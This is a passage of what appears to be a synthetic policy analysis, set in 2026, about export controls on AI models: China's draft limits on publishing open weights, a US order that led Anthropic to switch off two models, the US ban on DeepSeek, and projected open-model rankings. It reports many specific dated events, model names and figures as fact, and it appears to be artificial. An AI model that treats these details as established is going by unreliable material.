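- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability among the top ten models in the world

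The compute threshold exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. Training DeepSeek V4 Pro took only about a tenth of the threshold, and training Kimi K3 took about a fifth if Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens. The size threshold would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and MiniMax M4, with 2.74 trillion, but not DeepSeek V4 Pro or GLM-5.3.

The effect of the top-ten rule is harder to predict because rankings differ, as they did for GLM-5 in February. A model can also drop out of the top ten within months. If the developer could then publish it, the rule would only delay its release.

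A model that exceeds one of these thresholds could still be released. AsiaOne reports simplified licensing for open-source exports, and ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) describes the licences as automatic. But regardless of a model's size, the draft would ban its export if it was trained on what China calls "core data" and restrict its export if it was trained on "important data". Since the main Chinese developers don't publish their training data, outsiders couldn't tell which models these rules would affect.

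The rules on hacking could also reach further than the size limit. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The rules will hardly affect open-weight models if officials apply them only to specialised hacking tools, but they could stop Z.ai and Moonshot from publishing their best models if officials apply them to any model that can do these things.

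So far, Beijing has used its new powers sparingly. Exporters have had to register some transfers since the day the draft came out. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, on schedule, although the model is well over the proposed size limit. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had apparently not issued final rules by early December.

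### The American order against Anthropic

The US government's most drastic step of the year affected American models. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable or Mythos, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

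Sources give different reasons for the order. Mayer Brown cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. FDD attributes the order to Anthropic releasing Fable without first submitting it to a voluntary 30-day government test. Both may have contributed. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners that used Mythos, and after about three weeks it had lifted all the restrictions.

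The order was legally unusual because it treated using a model through an API as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or code was transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department didn't already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

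Beijing's draft is almost the reverse of this order, because it exempts APIs and controls the transfer of the model itself. Each government has focused on how foreigners usually get access to its own country's best models.

The order gave Chinese developers a strong selling point. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that no government had ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality before. He expected companies and governments to look at alternatives from Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Chinese open-model developers.

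Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, but the company had also just released GLM-5.2. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, dismissed the idea that American companies would leave the leading American labs for Chinese open models. His view is compatible with Triolo's, because a foreign government has more reason than an American company to fear an order based on nationality.

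Downloading a model gives customers limited protection against such orders. Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers. However, Kimi K3 needs so much hardware that most customers will rent it from a host that a government can regulate. Customers also depend on the developer, and now on Chinese export officials, for the next version.

### American restrictions on Chinese models

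Kimi K3's launch in July revived a debate in Washington about Chinese models. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) lists whether to restrict them in the United States as one of three difficult questions for American policy. Ideas included banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring labels that show where a model comes from. Officials were also threatening sanctions over distillation.

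The Department of Homeland Security issued its order against DeepSeek in late July but made it public only on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. The order requires 102 civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' applications built on DeepSeek's technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports no public sign that any agency had been using DeepSeek.

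The same article gives the possible transfer of federal data to China as the reason for the order, while the BBC, quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), found that the department had not specified the threats. Data transfer is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's own app and API, but not a copy that an agency runs on its own computers. Worries about hijacked agents or hidden flaws could justify banning local copies too, but then it is odd that the order applies only to DeepSeek, since the same worries apply to Kimi, Qwen and GLM models.

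China's Commerce Ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). American companies outside government can still use DeepSeek's models. Microsoft offers R1 to customers of its Azure cloud, as Tao (2026) pointed out in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the state-owned Global Times.

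Washington could also add DeepSeek to the Entity List, which stops American companies from exporting technology to listed firms without a licence. It had not done so by June, and had added no company since October 2025, the Miami Herald reported. Listing a company limits its access to American technology, but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has continued to publish leading models.

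Members of Congress have worked on bills about distillation, and the Remote Access Security Act would regulate foreigners' remote use of American technology. The act would not affect an American company that downloads Kimi.

### Talks between the two governments

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI.

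Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two sides would also exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that at the meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described an agreement on minimum safeguards but gave few details. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

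None of these reported agreements limits the publication of weights. Shared testing standards would be most relevant to open models. If both governments measured models' hacking ability the same way, China could use the results to decide which models need a security review, and Americans would have less reason to distrust the decision.

### What a restriction could reach

Nobody can recall published weights, so a restriction can affect only future releases, the companies that host or sell models, and the buyers subject to it.

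| Measure | What it could achieve | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on publishing new top models | Keeps the newest weights away from everyone abroad | Models already published |
| American ban on hosting Chinese models | Makes the largest models hard to use in the United States | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| American ban on buying them for government | Protects agencies and puts off some suppliers | Private use and undisclosed derivatives |
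| Labels showing a model's origin | Lets buyers choose | Companies that hide the origin |
| Sanctions on a developer | Makes chips, money and foreign customers harder to get | Downloads of its existing models |

A hosting ban would affect large models more than small ones. Few companies have enough hardware to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a government could watch the main hosts. It couldn't realistically find everyone who runs a small Qwen model on a laptop.

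Derivative models complicate every rule based on origin. A supplier that removed traces like those that revealed the origin of Cursor's Composer 2 could sell a derivative to an agency that had banned the original. Lawmakers would also have to decide when a derivative stops being Chinese, which is hard when an American company did most of the training, as with Composer 2.

Cheung and Wang argue that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Their argument concerns export law, which applies to what leaves the United States, so the government would need other powers to keep a Chinese model out of American companies.

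### Arguments for and against restrictions

The best argument for restricting open weights is that some models may be too dangerous to give to everyone. This mainly supports action by Beijing or the developers before release. After release, an American ban would apply to law-abiding companies, but criminals could still download the same model elsewhere. It would also take a tool away from defenders such as Hugging Face.

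American supporters of restrictions also worry about Chinese influence, and some Chinese writing supports that concern. Zhang Huibin, a law professor cited by Cheung and Wang, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them. His prediction is untested. A company that downloads Qwen under Apache 2.0 can retrain it, host it anywhere and replace it next year, so it depends on China much less than a country that has borrowed from a Chinese bank.

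Businesses object mainly to losing cheap models, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry says many American startups have already asked Washington not to cut off access. Restrictions would also hurt developers in China. Li Zixuan, a director at Z.ai, said the company has to publish its models to reach American customers because "people just don't accept your API".

FDD supports some controls on dangerous American models but thinks Washington should agree on them with its allies in advance. It argues that the sudden reversals in June pushed American companies towards Chinese models. Gradient Flow doesn't expect Chinese open models to disappear, but it advises businesses that fear a reversal in Beijing to have a backup provider and avoid products that work with only one family of models.

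The evidence supports narrow restrictions better than a ban based on country of origin. Agencies with sensitive data have good reason to avoid Chinese-hosted services, and developers of any nationality should test a model's hacking skills before they publish it. A ban on all Chinese weights would treat a small Qwen model on a researcher's laptop the same as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although their risks are very different.

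### If China's best models stayed at home

If Beijing stopped licensing open releases of its strongest models, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still lead the ranking because its weights are already public. The ranking would change with the next generation of models. One way to estimate that change is to remove the affected models from the current ranking. The scores below combine Artificial Analysis' November comparison with the approximate score that Lambert reported for Amazon's Ergo.

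| Place | Current ranking | Without Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters | Without any Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (46) | Ergo (38) | Ergo (38) |
| 2 | Ergo (38) | Hy4 (35) | Inkling 2 Small (31) |
| 3 | Hy4 (35) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33) | Mistral Large 4 (26) |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (33) | GLM-5.3 (32) | K2 Horizon and Beam 1.0 (18) |

(The comparison leaves out Meta's Muse Spark Open, which would rank somewhere near Inkling 2 Small, and Chinese models released since mid-November.)

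The United States would take first place whether Beijing withheld only the largest models or all of them. If Beijing withheld only the largest, several Chinese companies would be close behind and could catch up by building better models of just under 2 trillion parameters. A limit based on capability would be harder to avoid than one based on size. If Beijing withheld everything, open-model users would depend mostly on Amazon, Thinking Machines, Meta and Mistral.

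The best available open model would also fall further behind the closed frontier. By Raschka's measure, closed models took 84 days to improve from Ergo's level to Kimi K3.1 Pro's. If American open developers improved at the same speed, they would match Kimi 84 days after Ergo's release, in late February 2027. Closed models had reached Kimi's level around 1 September 2026, so the lag would then be about

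29 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 31 + 23 = 175 days

Kimi's own lag on release was 64 days. Even 175 days may be optimistic, given how long gpt-oss-120b remained the best American open model.

Outside developers could shorten the wait by training Kimi K3.1 Pro further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. But they would need a lot of computing power, and a large host would need a licence from Moonshot.

Less competition could also make American companies publish less. A Chinese withdrawal would increase demand for American open models, but without Kimi to match, Amazon or Meta could publish weaker models, keep its best ones closed and still have the top open-weight model in the world.
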